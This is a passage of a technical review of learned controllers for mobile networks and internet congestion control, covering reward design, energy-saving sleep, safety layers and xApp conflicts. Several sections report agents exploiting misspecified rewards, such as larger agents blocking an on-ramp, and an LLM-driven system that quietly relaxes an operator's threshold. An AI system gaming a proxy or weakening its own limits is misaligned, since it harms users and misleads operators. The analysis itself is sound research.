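### Holding traffic back to save energy

Simulations at the equipment maker Ericsson come closer to measuring what a network loses by saving energy. Masoudi, Ganjalizadeh and colleagues (2026) note in *Holistic Energy Performance Management* that a radio network's power use depends only weakly on its traffic, varying by around 10 per cent in live networks. Dividing resource blocks differently therefore probably saves little energy, and the large savings come from switching off parts of the radio.

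On the simulator's scale, a transmitting radio draws 119 units of power and an idle one about 71. Micro sleep, which takes effect almost instantly, draws 55. Deep sleep draws 1, but the radio needs 50 milliseconds to change state, so it can't enter deep sleep during the short gaps in ordinary traffic. The simulated scheduler lengthens the gaps by holding back non-urgent packets for 10, 30 or 60 milliseconds and then sending them together. The scheduler follows a fixed rule rather than a learned policy, but an agent rewarded for saving energy would face the same choice of whether to delay packets to save power.

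The simulation covered one carrier with 20 users and used 500 random runs for each setting. Sending the network's routine signals less often saved at most 2 per cent of power, because user traffic still interrupted the gaps between them. At low traffic, when users occupied 6.5 per cent of the resource blocks, adding 60-millisecond holds and deep sleep cut power by 58 per cent without changing throughput.

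At 25 per cent occupancy, the same setting left mean throughput intact but cut the minimum from 0.66 megabits per second to 0.26. An agent rewarded for energy and mean throughput would receive no penalty for that drop. At 42 per cent occupancy, throughput fell noticeably across the whole distribution. The loss depends heavily on load, so here too it could go undetected in a night-time trial.

The savings are also a best case. Masoudi and colleagues looked back over each simulated run to identify gaps long enough for deep sleep, and assumed that the radio had used them without harming service. A working controller has to predict the gaps. If it predicts badly, it either misses a saving or leaves the radio asleep when packets arrive.

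They measured power and throughput but not latency. They acknowledge that holding packets back may add delay, but argue that much mobile traffic, such as buffered video, tolerates it and that urgent traffic can use another carrier. That may be right, but a packet that arrives just as a 60-millisecond hold begins can wait the full 60 milliseconds. Saving power here directly adds delay, as in the earlier results on energy and queue length. A simulator can log every packet's delay, so this omission would be easy to correct.

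Energy use is hard to measure on a live network. Meters usually cover a whole piece of equipment, which several cells may share, whereas an agent may switch off a single carrier. Readings arrive after a delay and also reflect changes in traffic. Masoudi and colleagues therefore call for finer energy counters, without which an agent could be rewarded for a saving it did not cause.

### Rewarding a sender for speed, delay and loss

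Congestion control offers a test with latency explicitly in the reward. A computer sending data over the internet has to decide how fast to send, usually without knowing the capacity of the route. Sending too fast causes delay and packet loss. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent called Aurora to make this decision. Its reward is

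$$r = 10 \times \text{throughput} - 1000 \times \text{latency} - 2000 \times \text{loss},$$

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of packets sent. One more packet per second is therefore worth 10 milliseconds of extra latency, or half a percentage point of extra loss.

On an emulated link whose capacity changed every five seconds, Aurora nearly matched the throughput of BBR, a widely known hand-designed method, and had much lower latency. Compared with Copa, another hand-designed method, it had 4.2 per cent more throughput and 16 per cent more latency. These tests show that a weighted sum can produce a competitive controller, but the latency weight was the same in all of them. An early version of the work, called Custard, trained agents on other formulas, including one that divided throughput by latency and one that omitted latency. The experimenters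 compared these agents with methods hand-designed for the same formulas.

*Multi-Objective Congestion Control* (2021) gives more direct evidence. It compares two versions of Aurora, one weighted towards throughput and the other towards latency, with a single controller that takes the preferred balance as an input. The scores appear to be latency as a multiple of its minimum and throughput as a share of capacity. The throughput version had a latency score of 1.48, against 1.16 for the adjustable controller. The latency version had a throughput score of 0.66, against 0.89 for the adjustable controller.

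Each version of Aurora did poorly on the indicator with the smaller weight, as the theory predicts, but the two results come from different network conditions, and both compare Aurora with the adjustable controller. They support the direction of the effect but do not show how much a given change in the weight would reduce latency.

Aurora's reward also doesn't depend on how much capacity other senders get, and Aurora trained alone on each simulated link. In *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021), two senders training together with this kind of reward never settled into stable rates. The paper attributes this to each sender's limited view of the network and to changes in the other sender's behaviour as it learned.

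In *Fair-Aurora*, a university course report, Mbrice and Liu (2026) tried to repair the omission. They first reproduced Aurora in a simple simulator, where Aurora used 93.8 per cent of a changing link's capacity, compared with 65.5 per cent for CUBIC, a standard hand-designed method. They then changed one sender's reward and ran that sender against an unmodified Aurora. In some versions they added a penalty for exceeding an estimated fair share, and in others they raised the weight on packet loss. They kept the latency weight at 1,000 throughout.

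They measured fairness with Jain's index, which for two senders runs from 0.5, when one takes everything, to 1, when they share equally:

| Change to one sender's reward | Jain's index | Changed sender (Mbps) | Unmodified sender (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.901 | – | – |
| Fairness penalty of 0.5 | 0.806 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Fairness penalty of 2 | 0.876 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Fairness penalty of 5 | 0.638 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
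| Loss weight of 8,000 | 0.873 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Loss weight of 16,000 | 0.832 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

*Fair-Aurora* says in its abstract that modest reward changes gave the best fairness, but two unmodified senders were fairer than any pair in which one had a new reward. The largest fairness penalty produced the least fair outcome. Mbrice and Liu suggest the agent learned to speed up while it was alone on the link, when the penalty did not apply, and then kept its position. They trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

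The higher loss weight worked better against CUBIC. Unmodified Aurora took 9.5 times as much capacity as its competitor, and raising the loss weight to 8,000 reduced this to 5.2 times. The fairness penalty of 2, which was designed to make sharing fairer, increased it to 13 times. Giving more weight to loss, a recorded indicator, partly protected the competitor's share of capacity, which the reward omits, because a sender penalised more heavily for loss backs off when the link is crowded. The higher loss weight also reduced the two senders' combined throughput by about 16 per cent.

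### Whether stronger agents exploit a bad reward more

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made agents steadily more capable while keeping a flawed reward fixed, which none of the experiments above does. They worked outside telecommunications, with simulations of road traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and a video game. They wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards, trained agents on them and scored the results on a separate true objective. In their main experiment, they made the agents' neural networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger, depending on the simulation.

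In five of the nine cases, larger networks led to a lower true score, and in four of those five the drop came suddenly at a particular size. In the road simulation described earlier, small networks let cars join the motorway and slightly slowed everyone else, and only larger ones blocked the on-ramp. Tests on the small networks alone would have shown no sign of the blocking.

Besides bigger networks, three other changes made the problem worse. In another road test, agents that could adjust a car's acceleration more finely earned about the same proxy reward but a lower true score. In the video game, longer training first raised the true score and then reduced it. In the pandemic simulation, better infection data slightly lowered the true score.

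Whether larger neural networks lower the true score seems to depend on the type of flaw in the proxy, although nine cases are too few to estimate rates. Four proxies included the right considerations with the wrong weights, and the true score fell in only one of them. Four others replaced or left out a consideration, and the true score fell in three. In the pandemic simulation, for instance, the proxy ignored political cost, and larger neural networks imposed restrictions before the public could see a reason for them. A network agent whose reward omits energy is closer to this case than one whose reward gives energy too little weight.

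More capability didn't always lower the true score. In one version of the game, the proxy rewarded a pilot for surviving and penalised shooting. Larger networks survived longer and so passed more checkpoints, which raised the true score too. The experimenters also chose the proxies themselves, so five failures out of nine is weak evidence of how often an ordinary reward would fail.

*PandORA* shows a similar pattern on a small scale. When the reward weighted throughput heavily and sensor packets lightly, an agent that controlled both slices and schedulers had higher throughput but sent fewer sensor packets than one that controlled only slices. This held at both discount factors. But with the larger sensor weight and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent with both controls sent the most sensor packets of all. The extra control seems to help whichever indicator the reward makes worth improving.

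Checking past correlations between the proxy and the true score would not have caught most of the failures, because in most of Pan and colleagues' simulations the two remained positively correlated even in agents that were exploiting the proxy. Pan and colleagues also tested automatic detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. Each detector performed close to guessing on at least one task, so an operator couldn't rely on any of them alone.

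### What emulation cannot show

Colosseum gives a much better test than equations alone, because real software has to encode, schedule and deliver each packet. But its radio conditions come from models and earlier measurements, and its traffic comes from a generator that follows a set pattern. A generator that keeps requesting 4 megabits per second can't reproduce how real applications respond to poor service. For example, a video player may switch to a lower resolution, which reduces the load and makes the network's figures look better while the customer sees a worse picture.

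*PandORA* also used only one base station, so its tests could not measure interference in neighbouring cells or traffic displaced onto them. The main tests lasted about 38 hours in total, so they would probably miss a failure that occurs once a month. The emulator's power use would not settle the energy question either, because servers and software-defined radios lack the large amplifiers and cooling equipment of a commercial site.

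Even small differences between test systems can affect an agent's performance. The early version of Aurora ran at close to full capacity on a simulated link with 64 milliseconds of latency, but its throughput collapsed on an emulated link with the same setting. Jay and colleagues traced the failure to 2 or 3 milliseconds of random variation in the emulator's delay, a kind of variation common in real networks. The agent responded by reducing its sending rate, because its reward penalised latency and it had trained on links where rising latency always meant a queue.

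Experimenters on the Colosseum emulator can measure end-to-end latency because, unlike an operator, they control both ends of the link. They could load the low-latency slice until its buffer fills, record when each packet leaves and arrives, and check whether an agent that shortens the buffer also delivers packets sooner.

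## Experiments with explicit limits or adjustable preferences

Several research groups have given network agents a stated limit on service quality, or a preference that an operator can change later. These agents mostly protected service better than the agents tested against them, but the limits did not always hold. Most of the limits were applied as penalties, so their effect still depended on a weight that someone had chosen. Every agent that controlled a network did so in a simulator or emulator. All but one of the mobile-network studies below come from the equipment maker Ericsson, and two of those use proprietary simulators, which makes their results hard for outsiders to check.

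### Weights and targets as inputs

MOCC, the controller from *Multi-Objective Congestion Control*, is an early example of an agent that takes the weights on its objectives as an input. A user can't directly set a latency limit, such as 20 milliseconds, and has to try different weights until latency falls below it.

In *Multi-agent reinforcement learning for intent-based service assurance in cellular networks*, Perepu, Martins and colleagues (2022) gave each agent its target and the current reading as inputs, so an operator can change the target while the agent runs. The experiment emulated two base stations and three services (video calls, low-latency traffic and sensors) with four users each. The agents adjusted each service's packet priority or its users' maximum bit rate. In the tests, the video target for 75 per cent of users rose from a quality score of 3 out of 5 to 3.5. The packet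 loss limits were 2 per cent for low-latency traffic and 4 per cent for sensors.

They compared the full system with versions that could adjust only priorities or only bit rates. They report that it met every target when the network had enough resources, and favoured the more important services when it did not. The reward for each service is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|o - g|}{\Delta},$$

where *o* is the reading, *g* the target and Δ a scaling factor. This formula turns "at most 2 per cent" into "exactly 2 per cent". A low-latency service that loses no packets gets the same reward as one that loses 4 per cent, twice the limit. The agent therefore has a reason to use up any slack, even if no other service needs the capacity.

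The scaling also gives unequal weight to failures in different services. If Δ is the full width of the indicator's range, losing 10 per cent of low-latency packets counts as 0.08, while a video score one point below its target counts as 0.25. The operator would have to give low-latency traffic about three times the priority of video for the two failures to count equally.

The low-latency service also has no latency target, although the emulator records latency. The video target covers only three of the four users, so the fourth can receive any quality.

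### Overriding an unsafe allocation

*SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) adds an action filter to an agent that divides resource blocks among slices, one of which carries real traffic from virtual-reality games. The agent's objective is to use as few blocks as possible within two latency limits, one on the long-run average and one on each slicing window (the interval between two allocation decisions).

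The limit on the average is part of the reward. If a slice has latency *l* and the acceptable latency is *c*₂, the latency term is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_1 (l - c_2)}},$$

where *c*₁ sets how steeply the term falls. With *c*₂ at 20 milliseconds and *c*₁ at 0.5 per millisecond, the term is 0.99 at 10 milliseconds, 0.5 at 20 and 0.01 at 30. Going from 10 milliseconds to 5 adds less than 0.01, so the agent has little reason to keep latency far below the limit if a higher latency would free some blocks. The designer still has to choose how much this term counts against block use.

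A separate safety layer enforces the limit in each window. It uses a regression model that predicts latency from the current traffic mix, the proposed allocation and the latency in the previous window. If the predicted latency is over the limit, the layer replaces the proposal with the nearest allocation that it predicts to be safe. For example, if the agent proposed 20 per cent of the bandwidth for the gaming slice and the model predicted that anything under 28 per cent would be too slow, the layer would raise the share to about 28 per cent. Because the model predicts latency itself, an operator can change the limit without retraining the model.

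Nagib and colleagues report reductions of up to 83 per cent in average latency, 93 per cent in window violations and 22 per cent in resource use, compared with their baselines. These maximums may come from comparisons with different baselines. The percentages also don't show how often their method still broke the limit. If a baseline broke it in 100 windows, a 93 per cent reduction would leave about seven violations.

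The filter can miss a customer's bad experience because it checks the average latency across a slice's users. If nine players have a latency of 10 milliseconds and one has 60, the average is 15, which meets a limit of 20. The filter also needs at least one allocation that it predicts to be safe, and a badly overloaded base station may not have one.

### A penalty for sleeping at the wrong time

Veiksaar and Bouton (2026), in *Temporally Consistent Graph Q-Networks for Intelligent Network Control*, tested energy saving under a throughput limit. They simulated 1,000 users and 21 sectors, each the area that one side of a radio site serves, with four carriers per sector. Hourly traffic volumes came from over 100 live base stations. Once an hour, the controller chose which sectors' 2,100 MHz carriers to put to sleep. The aim was to save energy while keeping average throughput above 50 megabits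 per second for users of the 1,800 MHz carrier, which stayed on.

Each sector contributes one of three rewards to the total:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the carrier sleeps and throughput is above 50} \\ -\lambda & \text{if the carrier sleeps and throughput is 50 or below} \\ -P & \text{if the carrier stays awake,} \end{cases}$$

where *P* is the sector's power use on a scale from 0 to 1.

The choice of λ fixes how much risk the agent should accept. If sleeping would break the limit with probability *p*, it has a higher expected reward than staying awake when

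$$p < \frac{1+P}{1+\lambda} .$$

With *P* at 0.5, a λ of 9 allows a 15 per cent risk, and reducing the risk to 1 per cent requires a λ of 149. This calculation ignores later hours and other sectors. With a chance constraint, the operator could specify 1 per cent directly.

Veiksaar and Bouton compared their controller with a fixed rule and two earlier learning methods. The fixed rule let the carrier sleep at night if it was less than 10 per cent full, and woke it when the 1,800 MHz carrier passed 25 per cent. This rule was more cautious than the learned controllers. The new controller and GQN, one of the earlier methods, both kept the carrier asleep for about eight hours a day, counting only hours in which the throughput limit held. But the new controller broke the limit about a third as often.

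Both had trained on the same reward, so the improvement came from better learning, not a better objective. The new controller also learns to predict throughput across the whole network, which helps it coordinate the sectors. GQN and the third learning method ended with the same total reward despite behaving very differently, so the reward evidently did not determine how many violations an operator should accept in exchange for an extra hour of sleep.

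The formula also has a gap, because its penalty applies only to sectors with a sleeping carrier. When one sector's carrier goes to sleep and some of its users move to a neighbouring sector where all the carriers are awake, throughput in that neighbouring sector can drop below 50 megabits per second without reducing the reward through the penalty.

To test adaptation, the experimenters added limits of 15 megabits per second on the 800 MHz carrier and 100 on the 3,500 MHz carrier. They trained for 2,500 steps, a tenth of the original training. Controllers that had learned the earlier task adapted much faster than one trained from scratch, and they did better than the baselines from the start. But at one decision an hour, 2,500 steps would take 104 days on a single live network.

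The new limits also suited the method, because the controller had already learned to predict throughput on both those carriers. A limit on latency would be a harder test, because the controller neither observes nor predicts latency.

### A limit in megabits per second

*Mobile Network Control with a World Model* (Bouton, Mitsioni and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to cell sleep, planning with a learned model of how the network responds to actions. This world model predicts how each carrier's load and throughput change when another carrier goes to sleep. Every hour, the controller draws 100 possible sequences of sleep decisions and uses the model to predict their results. It keeps the best 20 and draws new sequences similar to them. After four rounds of this, it applies the first decision of the best sequence.

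The objective is to keep the 2,600 MHz carrier awake for as few hours as possible. Whenever that carrier sleeps, average throughput on the 1,800 MHz carrier must stay above 50 or 60 megabits per second. This limit is used only at the planning stage, so an operator can change it without retraining the model.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing a limit against tuned weights. The experimenters trained a standard reinforcement-learning agent in the same simulator with penalties of 40, 60 and 100 for breaking the limit. They also included a fixed rule that allowed sleep only between 1 and 7 a.m., and ran the tests on ten new four-day scenarios. Changing the penalty moved the learning agent between more sleep and fewer violations, but for every penalty, some version of the planner dominated the agent. The agent trained on about 20,000 simulated hours, similar to the world model's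 21,600.

The planner also uses a penalty, so the result doesn't show that limits work better than weights. The penalty is 1 for an hour awake and 10 for a predicted violation, so the planner will accept a violation risk of up to about 10 per cent for an hour of sleep. Its advantage may come from predicting and planning ahead. A closer comparison would use a learning agent that raises its own penalty until the limit holds, as in the Lagrangian method. The practical benefit of limits is easier to accept, since an operator can understand 50 megabits per second more easily than a penalty of 60.

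Planning for 60 megabits per second provided a safety margin, because Bouton and colleagues counted violations at 50 throughout. The margin reduced violations, but the carrier spent somewhat less time asleep. World models that predicted a range of outcomes also made the planner more cautious. In one example, a planner with a single prediction missed a drop in throughput and broke the limit twice, while one that allowed for uncertainty woke the carrier in time.

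### A week of live data without live control

The same study uses data from a live network of 150 sectors, but the controller never changed that network's settings. The experimenters replayed one week of records and worked out what the controller would have done with two carriers:

| Controller | Throughput limit (Mbps) | Sleep per carrier (hours/day) | Time 1,800 MHz carrier at least 60% full | Switches per day |
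|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rule | – | 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.9 |
| Single prediction | 50 | 18.4 | 1.9% | 3.3 |
| Single prediction | 60 | 13.4 | 1.1% | 3.7 |
| Range of predictions | 50 | 16.0 | 2.2% | 4.1 |
| Range of predictions | 60 | 11.0 | 1.5% | 4.3 |

Bouton and colleagues could not measure the throughput that would have resulted from decisions that were never made. They therefore assumed that all traffic from a sleeping carrier would move to the 1,800 MHz carrier in the same sector, and counted how often that carrier would be at least 60 per cent full. On this pessimistic assumption, the most aggressive controller would quadruple the hours of sleep and raise the time at high load from about 0.7 to 3.2 hours a week. The objective had no term for congestion, and the researchers suggest that it may need one. It also had no term for switching, and the number of switches roughly doubled.

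The single-prediction rows deserve particular caution. They come from a type of world model that, in a separate check on the same live data, barely responded when the controller switched a carrier off and kept predicting roughly the recorded load. A planner that relies on such a model may predict little harm from any amount of sleep, in which case a throughput limit offers little protection. The models behind the other two rows did respond to the switch-off, but they led to more time at high load under the same limit, despite less sleep, which may mean that their predictions were poor.

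### From a request to a radio setting

All of these systems require the operator to write the objective in the form the agent expects. Demirel and colleagues built a longer chain of steps that starts from an ordinary sentence. In one test, the operator asks for the highest cell throughput, with an average of at least 7 megabits per second for streaming users "whenever possible".

A small language model, fine-tuned for the job, turns the sentence into an optimisation template, a structured file with one objective and a list of limits. Each limit specifies a service, an indicator, a threshold and a way to summarise the readings, such as the mean or the 95th percentile.

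An optimiser reads the template and looks for a suitable value of ω for each service. As described earlier, ω is the weight that balances delivered bits against radio resources. Once a second, the optimiser observes the results of the current values, updates a statistical model of how the indicators respond, and chooses new values. The controller then uses ω to pick a signal format for each packet in less than a millisecond.

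If a limit keeps failing, a second language model recommends raising, lowering or keeping the threshold and writes a short justification. Fixed rules set the size of the change, and the optimiser continues with the revised template.

All the tests ran in a simulator. One request combined best-effort broadband with a service that needed 99.99 per cent reliability. The system exceeded that target for 94 per cent of a two-minute run and fell short for about seven seconds. For the reliable service, it had far fewer failed transmissions than the conventional method and an earlier reinforcement-learning agent. Its broadband throughput was about the same as that of an agent trained specifically for throughput. The conventional method was set to allow 1 per cent of transmissions to fail, so part of the gain in reliability probably comes from a stricter goal rather than a better controller.

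In the test with the 7-megabit limit, Demirel and colleagues compared a fixed threshold with one that the system could relax. Cell throughput rose by 4.79 per cent once the system began to relax it. They attribute this to radio resources moving from users with persistently poor signals to users with better ones. The words "whenever possible" permit that, but a minimum rate usually exists to protect people with poor signals, and a figure for the whole cell doesn't show how much they lost.

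### Where a requirement can drop out

The translation is the most obvious weak point. The fine-tuned language model produced a fully correct template for 980 of 1,000 test requests, compared with 113 before fine-tuning. At least four of the 20 faulty templates lacked a limit from the request. Ten had the wrong scope, which could turn a limit for each user into a limit for the whole cell. All 20 were valid files, so a format check would have accepted them. The test requests also resembled the artificial ones used in training, and operators' own wording may be less predictable.

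The training requests covered seven indicators, including latency, throughput and two error rates, but not coverage or energy consumption. Demirel and colleagues nevertheless introduce the idea with a request to maximise coverage and minimise energy consumption. To handle that request, the translator would have to express both objectives without having been trained on an example of either.

A correct template can still contain a limit that the rest of the chain cannot enforce. One sample template caps the 95th percentile of latency at 20 milliseconds, but the controller's rewards cover only bits and radio resources. The optimiser can search for a value of ω that happens to keep latency within the limit, but there may be no such value if packets are late because too many users share the cell.

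The system can also weaken a limit after everything else has worked. In one logged example, throughput averaged 6.92 megabits per second, with a low of 3.08, against a threshold of 7. The system lowered the threshold to 6.92, which the average met, although the lowest reading was still less than half of the operator's original threshold.

In the experiments, each adjustment could change the threshold by at most 0.08 megabits per second, and the adjustments during one alert could total at most 0.40. The threshold could never go below 5. However, the published procedure renews the 0.40 allowance at each new alert, so five alerts could lower the threshold from 7 to 5. The system records every change with its justification, so an operator who reads the log can see that the limit is no longer the one in the original request.

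### Unfamiliar traffic and violations while learning

Nagib and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether limits hold in unfamiliar conditions, using extreme and changing traffic and varying the latency limits. They point out that earlier studies of constrained slicing did not test substantial overload or large changes in conditions, which push an agent into risky exploration. Their own safety layer depends on a prediction learned from past data, so it is likely to be least reliable in those same conditions.

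The two sleep controllers faced a milder test, because the experimenters generated the new evaluation scenarios in the same way as the training scenarios. The test therefore did not cover unfamiliar kinds of traffic, such as the crowd at a newly opened stadium.

Demirel and colleagues varied the number of gaming users from 18 to 108, alongside people browsing the web. At low load, throughput varied with the weights in a similar way for both services, although gaming users had far higher speeds. At very high load, the best combinations of weights for each service shrank to a small region, so weights chosen on a quiet network may serve a busy one badly. This is a good reason to use an optimiser that keeps adjusting them. Conditions are harder still on a production network, where measurements arrive late and in aggregated form, as Lu and colleagues note.

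An agent can also break limits while it is still learning. Veiksaar and Bouton tracked violations during training. Their controller started with entirely random decisions and reduced the randomness over 17,500 steps. The world model also learned from simulations in which carriers switched on and off at random. An operator is unlikely to allow such randomness on a live network, so live records contain few unusual decisions. This is one reason a model trained on them may fail to learn the effects of a decision.

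Some learning has to continue after deployment. Nagib and colleagues warn that an ordinary agent might make thousands of poor decisions while it adjusts to a real network, and their safety layer checks each decision during that period. Demirel and colleagues' optimiser experiments on the running network, so users experience every value of ω that it tries. Restricting each trial to values near the best ones found so far reduced violations of a 10 per cent limit on failed transmissions and raised throughput.

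### Indicators with no reward and no limit

Each system left something out of both its reward and its limits:

| System | Rewarded | Limited or given a target | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with service targets | Closeness to the targets | Video quality, packet loss | Latency, energy |
| Slicing with a safety layer | Low block use, acceptable latency | Average latency of a slice's users | Energy, each user's own latency |
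| Sleep controller with a penalty | Sleep, low power when awake | Average throughput per carrier | Latency, number of switches |
| Sleep controller with a world model | Hours of sleep | Average throughput on one carrier | Latency, congestion, number of switches |
| Request-to-setting system (7 Mbps test) | Cell throughput | Streaming users' data rate | Latency, energy |

Most of these are omitted indicators that the operator could add. Latency in the sleep studies is harder to add. The world-model study's simulator estimates a snapshot of load and throughput for each hour and does not follow individual packets through a queue, so its experimenters would need a different simulator to set a limit on delay.

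Even the energy objective is a proxy in both sleep studies. Neither reports how much electricity its controller saved. Bouton and colleagues report hours of sleep instead, because the saving depends on the radio hardware and on how each operator configures it. Two networks could therefore gain the same number of sleep hours but cut their electricity bills by quite different amounts.

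## Experiments with several agents on one network

An operator can install several xApps on one network, often from different suppliers, and give each a single goal. For example, one saves energy, another raises throughput and a third keeps calls from dropping as people move between cells. An indicator left out of one agent's objective may be another agent's whole objective, but nothing in this arrangement makes the agents balance one another. When two of them control the same setting, the base station follows the most recent command, so an agent that acts more often has more influence. *QACM* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2024) cites an earlier test in which throughput fell by about half when an energy-saving xApp and a throughput-maximising xApp ran together on one slice.

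### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three types of conflict between xApps. The same three researchers at University College Dublin illustrate each type in a later paper, *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026).

In a *direct* conflict, two xApps try to set the same parameter. For example, an xApp that improves coverage and one that manages handovers (the passing of a phone from one cell to the next) may send different transmit-power settings to the same cell.

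In an *indirect* conflict, one xApp changes a parameter that is known to affect another xApp's indicator but is outside that xApp's control. For example, when the coverage xApp tilts an antenna, more calls may drop. The handover xApp is meant to limit dropped calls but can't change the tilt.

In an *implicit* conflict, nobody has recorded a link between the changed parameter and the damaged indicator. Suppose a load-balancing xApp moves users out of a crowded cell into its neighbours. An energy-saving xApp, which has no information about the move, lowers the neighbours' transmit power. The moved users then get a weak signal, and more handovers fail.

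Whether a conflict is indirect or implicit depends on the operator's records rather than on radio physics. An implicit conflict becomes indirect once someone notices the link and adds it to the database.

An operator could avoid all three types of conflict by buying one agent that handles every objective, using the weights or limits discussed earlier. Wadud and colleagues object that this would tie the operator to a single supplier again, which Open RAN is supposed to prevent. Separate agents can also be trained jointly, but they then have to share data, which rival suppliers may refuse to do. Wadud and colleagues instead propose a controller that leaves the xApps unchanged and resolves conflicts between them.

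### How QACM chooses a compromise

QACM, short for QoS-Aware Conflict Mitigation, gives each xApp's indicator a threshold, such as a minimum throughput. A prediction model estimates each indicator at every candidate value of the disputed parameter. QACM then converts the indicators to a common scale, which measures how many standard deviations each value lies from its mean. For an indicator that should be high, the shortfall of xApp *i* at setting *p* is

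$$d_i(p) = \max\left(0,\; q_i - U_i(p)\right),$$

where *U*ᵢ is the predicted indicator and *q*ᵢ its threshold. For an indicator that should be low, such as power consumption, the subtraction runs the other way. QACM selects the setting that minimises

$$\zeta \sum_i w_i\, d_i(p) - \left(\sum_i s_i(p)\right)^2 .$$

Here *w*ᵢ is the priority of xApp *i*, *s*ᵢ is 1 if that xApp meets its threshold and 0 if it doesn't, and ζ sets the balance between the two parts. The priorities add up to 1, and ζ was 1,000 in the published tests.

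Suppose an energy-saving xApp and a throughput xApp dispute a cell's transmit power, with equal priorities:

| Transmit power | Throughput shortfall | Energy shortfall | Thresholds met | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 199 |
| Medium | 0 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| High | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 149 |

QACM selects medium power. If several settings met both thresholds, they would all score −4, because doing better than a threshold requires does not improve the score. The slack problem with limits therefore applies here too.

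QACM is meant to satisfy as many xApps as possible, but with ζ at 1,000 its formula doesn't always do that. Suppose three xApps have equal priorities. One setting satisfies two of them and leaves the third 0.9 short, which scores 296. Another leaves all three 0.2 short and scores 200. QACM would choose the second, lower-scoring setting, even though it satisfies none of the xApps. With ζ at 1 it would choose the first, so an operator has to tune ζ as one more weight.

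The main case studies used five invented xApps whose indicators follow bell-shaped curves. In one case, two xApps called for different values of the same parameter, 18 and 25. QACM set it to about 27, which met both thresholds. A standard method from game theory, which maximises the product of the xApps' scores, set it to about 23 and met only one.

But the compromise at 27 left a third xApp, whose preferred setting was 15, below its threshold. QACM kept the setting at 27 when it was run again with all three xApps at equal priority. Raising the third xApp's priority to 0.7 moved the setting to about 18, where that xApp met its threshold but one of the original two no longer did. QACM can find a setting that meets every xApp's threshold if one exists. Otherwise, the operator's priorities help determine which xApps fall short, much as reward weights help determine which objectives a single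 agent sacrifices.

### Lower transmit power in a simulated Dublin

Wadud and colleagues tested QACM in a simulated network of 13 cells and 117 users in a small area of central Dublin, with cell positions taken from a public database. In their example, an energy-saving xApp lowers the transmit power, and throughput falls below its SLA bound. Throughput stays there for 10 seconds because the simulated system waits that long before checking for a conflict. The system then identifies a direct conflict with the handover xApp over transmit power and starts QACM, which changes the power to a compromise level. Both throughput and energy efficiency then rise above their bounds.

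This shows that the whole sequence can work, but it is a single plotted example. The paper gives no figures for the change in power or for how much of the energy saving remained. The 10-second wait is also long for an xApp, since one that acts every 100 milliseconds could make 100 decisions in that time.

The paper's main result is about how quickly software can classify a conflict once the check begins. In the Dublin simulation, written rules took 0.41 milliseconds and neural networks took about 0.12. A user wouldn't notice the difference after a 10-second wait, though it could matter to a controller with thousands of cases to classify. The neural networks agreed with the rules almost perfectly, but the rules had supplied the correct answers for training and testing, so this agreement measures how well the networks imitate the rules, including any mistakes in them.

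QACM also depends on good predictions. If the throughput model is too optimistic, QACM may choose a power level that still breaks the bound. According to *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (2024), the method still needs more sophisticated prediction models and tests in real deployments.

### Predicting a conflict before deployment

An operator would prefer to know about a conflict before installing the xApps. Testing every combination at every speed would take too long, so Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, test each xApp alone and combine the records. They assume that the latest command always applies and that neither xApp would behave very differently if the other were present. An xApp's influence then depends on how often it acts. If xApp *i* sends a command every τᵢ seconds,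 its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1/\tau_i}{\sum_j 1/\tau_j}.$$

Suppose an energy-saving xApp acts every 2 seconds and a throughput xApp every 10, which gives them weights of five sixths and one sixth. If throughput is below 1.5 megabits per second 30 per cent of the time when only the energy-saving xApp runs, and 5 per cent of the time when only the throughput xApp runs, the prediction for both together is about 26 per cent. Swapping the intervals reduces it to about 9 per cent. An operator could therefore use the method to choose how often each xApp may act.

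Two xApps that act equally often don't always have equal influence. If both act once a second but one always acts 0.2 seconds after the other, its commands stay in force for 0.8 seconds out of every second. Brach del Prever and colleagues propose adjusting the weights for this. (Their worked example, put through their own formula, gives the larger weight to the wrong xApp.)

They tested the method on the Colosseum emulator with one base station and three users. The energy-saving xApp removed resource blocks from the slices three at a time, and the throughput xApp added them three at a time. The table compares distributions for the broadband slice using the largest gap between two cumulative curves, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap:

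| Recorded quantity | Gap between the two xApps, each alone | Prediction error, both every 1 s | Prediction error, energy every 2 s, throughput every 10 s | Prediction error, energy every 10 s, throughput every 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource blocks | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Throughput | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Buffer occupancy | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The method predicted throughput well. Its largest error in predicting resource blocks came when the energy saver acted more often. Brach del Prever and colleagues explain that this xApp guarantees enough blocks to meet demand and removes them gradually, so the network seldom reached the low allocations the method predicted.

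The buffer results are less reassuring than the paper suggests. A weighted average of two curves always lies between them, so if the measured curve had also stayed between them, the error could not have exceeded 0.13. The error was larger in all three tests, so at some queue lengths the two xApps together produced a result outside the range between their separate results. Variation between test sessions may explain this, and the average gap was small, at 0.03 or less. But buffer occupancy is the usual proxy for latency, and rare long queues matter a great deal to low-latency traffic.

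The test was also easy for the network. The three users together requested 3.5 megabits per second, and the very different block allocations had only a modest effect on throughput and queues. The study doesn't report energy use, and Masoudi and colleagues' results suggest that using fewer blocks may save little electricity.

### When to leave a conflict alone

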